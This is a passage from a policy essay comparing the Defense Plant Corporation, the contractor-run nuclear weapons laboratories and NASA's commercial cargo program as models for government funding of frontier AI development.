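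| Possible profit | Earnings on war supplies and an option to buy the factory | A yearly fee | Whatever was left of fixed payments, plus sales to others |
| Outcome | Vast war production, then sales to industry, some far below cost | Weapons maintained for decades without explosive tests, but some large cost overruns | Two working cargo services and one failed supplier |

### The Defense Plant Corporation

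In 1940 the United States needed more weapons factories, but companies were afraid to build capacity that would be useless in peacetime. During the First World War, many had added the cost of a new factory to the price of their supplies and then kept the factory. This time the government chose to own the new factories. It directly financed two thirds of about $25 billion in new industrial facilities during the Second World War, according to White's *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (1949).

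The largest share went through the Defense Plant Corporation, part of a federal lending agency called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Henderson's *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* puts its authorized projects at nearly $9 billion. That was about 4% of GDP in a wartime year, equivalent to about $1.3 trillion as a share of 2026 GDP. The corporation financed factories that other agencies requested rather than choosing them itself, and the War Department's requests accounted for almost half of the money.

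Under the first lease, the carmaker Packard was to make 800 aircraft engines a month, a third of them for the United States and the rest for Britain. The corporation put $8 million into machinery and received $1,500 in rent for each engine made for the United States. At full production this would bring in $400,000 a month, enough to recover the $8 million in 20 months. But Packard could include the rent in the price of the engines, so the government was largely paying the rent to itself.

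Packard could also buy the machinery later. The price was the original cost plus 4% interest a year, minus either 10% depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever gave the higher price. After five years of full production, the company would have paid about $5.6 million. Packard could benefit if the machinery was still useful in peacetime, while the government would be left with it if it was not. American Affairs describes this as separating asset risk, which the government took on, from operating risk, which stayed with private firms. Wartime taxes took up to 95% of excess profits, so the option may have mattered more to some firms than their wartime earnings.

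Selling the factories took time. In Time's *For Sale*, the corporation's executives tell senators that they can't put any factory up for sale during the war because the military may need it again the next day. The U.S. Congress (1944) directed officials to get, as nearly as possible, "the fair value" of surplus property, which could be much less than the property had cost. The government spent about $200 million on a steel mill in Geneva, Utah, and sold it to U.S. Steel in 1946 for $47.5 million. By September 1947, officials had sold plants valued at about $2.1 billion and still had about $3 billion worth to sell.

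A government could build a data center and lease it to an AI developer on similar terms, but the purchase option would be worth much less. Under Packard's formula, a $100 billion data center would cost $76 billion after four years, when many of its chips would be out of date. The developer would be unlikely to buy it at that price. A Defense Plant Corporation for AI would suit power plants and buildings, which last for decades, better than chips.

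### The nuclear weapons laboratories

American Affairs traces today's government-owned, contractor-operated facilities to the wartime leases. But a contractor at a nuclear weapons laboratory has no option to buy the site and no product to sell. The government owns Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, approves their work and reimburses their costs. The contractors employ the staff and receive a fee that depends partly on how officials rate their performance.

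The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006, for a fee of less than $10 million a year toward the end. The government then hired a company that the university had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and others, and offered it up to about $79 million a year. Officials hoped that commercial management and a larger fee would make the laboratory safer and more efficient.

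In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed incorrectly burst at an underground storage site, which then stopped accepting waste for nearly three years. Officials cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for the year from a possible $63 million to about $6 million, and the contractor eventually lost the contract after they put it up for competition. Taxpayers paid hundreds of millions of dollars for the recovery. The fee gave managers a reason to avoid mistakes, but it was far too small to cover the cost of a serious one.

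Costs can also grow when the state reimburses them. The National Ignition Facility, Livermore's laser for fusion research, opened in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the original estimate. In 2022 it produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. The state has a good reason to fund such work, because private investors would hardly have waited that long for a result with no immediate commercial use. Frontier models have paying customers, so that reason does not apply to them.

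### NASA's commercial cargo program

NASA needed a new way to supply the space station when it decided to retire the space shuttle. In 2006 it promised two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, a fixed payment for each agreed milestone they reached. Some milestones were technical, such as passing a design review, and others required the companies to raise private money.

Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough money, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million. NASA replaced the company with Orbital Sciences, an established space company. SpaceX eventually received $396 million for development and Orbital $288 million, and each contributed more than half of its total development cost. Both finished late, SpaceX in 2012 and Orbital in 2013, but NASA did not reimburse them for the delays.

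NASA also became the companies' customer. In December 2008, before either had reached the space station, NASA ordered 12 deliveries from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy at the time. The SpaceX order was worth about four times the total development money the company would get from NASA, so investors could see how it might earn its costs back.

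SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion on the same rocket, depending on how it managed the work. The model relied on earlier NASA projects, so the savings are uncertain, but even a large error would leave SpaceX's rocket much cheaper.

The program is the most encouraging of the three cases for anyone who wants public funding and market discipline together. However, NASA knew it needed cargo delivered to the station and could easily check whether it had arrived. Success is harder to define for a frontier model. If officials paid a developer for reaching certain test scores, the developer might train the model to do well on those tests without making it much more useful.

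### Which incentives survived

Competition survived in all three cases, but in very different forms. The government can replace the contractor at Los Alamos, but the University of California has been part of every team that has run the laboratory, and most of the staff stay whoever wins. Bidders therefore compete mainly for a management fee. After World War II, the government used the sale of its aluminum plants to help Reynolds and Kaiser challenge Alcoa's near-monopoly.

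The Defense Plant Corporation also had to avoid giving its tenants an unfair advantage. White notes that it often charged rent that covered depreciation, so that firms in government factories could not easily undercut firms that had paid for their own. A government that leased computers to one AI developer would need to charge similar rent to avoid driving away investors in that developer's rivals.

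NASA kept two suppliers, which protected it when Orbital lost a rocket in 2014 and SpaceX lost one in 2015. But it did not always get lower prices. NASA's inspector general found in 2018 that SpaceX would charge about 50% more per kilogram under the next round of contracts, while Orbital's successor company would charge about 15% less.

The chance to sell to commercial customers made the biggest difference between the two suppliers in the same NASA program. SpaceX used the Falcon 9 to launch satellites for companies around the world, and these sales helped it attract more private investment. Orbital's Antares rocket found almost no work besides carrying cargo for NASA, so it depended on the government.

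Staff at the weapons laboratories earn salaries and have no shares that could make them rich if their work succeeds. Sandia lets employees leave to start a company and return within a fixed period if it fails, but few weapons researchers are working on something they could sell. SpaceX could offer its engineers shares even though NASA paid for part of their work. An AI developer with a similar contract could keep offering shares, but a state laboratory could not.

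Public money can also leave researchers freer to start companies than private money does. NBER reports that when federal funding fell for researchers at 22 American universities, their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, while their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. Companies had replaced some of the lost money and often claimed ownership of the results. A government that funds AI research without taking ownership of it could therefore encourage new competitors, as long as they can afford the compute.

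A company has more reason to push its suppliers for lower prices when it keeps the savings. SpaceX received fixed payments from NASA, so it kept every dollar it saved, and it made many parts itself when suppliers asked too much. A laboratory contractor that is reimbursed for its costs has much less reason to bargain.

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation helped relieve shortages without replacing private buyers. Early in the war it ordered about $1.9 billion of machine tools before manufacturers knew exactly which ones they would need. When a manufacturer bought a tool, the government's order for it lapsed. Toolmakers could expand early because they had a guaranteed buyer, and Henderson reports that the government had to keep only a tiny fraction of the tools. A similar standing order for AI chips could increase supply rather than just raise prices, although unsold chips would lose value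 faster than unsold machine tools.

NASA's program was the only one in which investors could end a project by refusing to fund it. No shareholder could close Los Alamos, and no private lender could have stopped a wartime factory that the War Department wanted. But Rocketplane Kistler lost its public money because it could not raise private money. A government could set the same condition for an AI developer, for example by offering $2 billion toward a $20 billion model only if investors put up the other $18 billion. It then could not build a model that investors had rejected.
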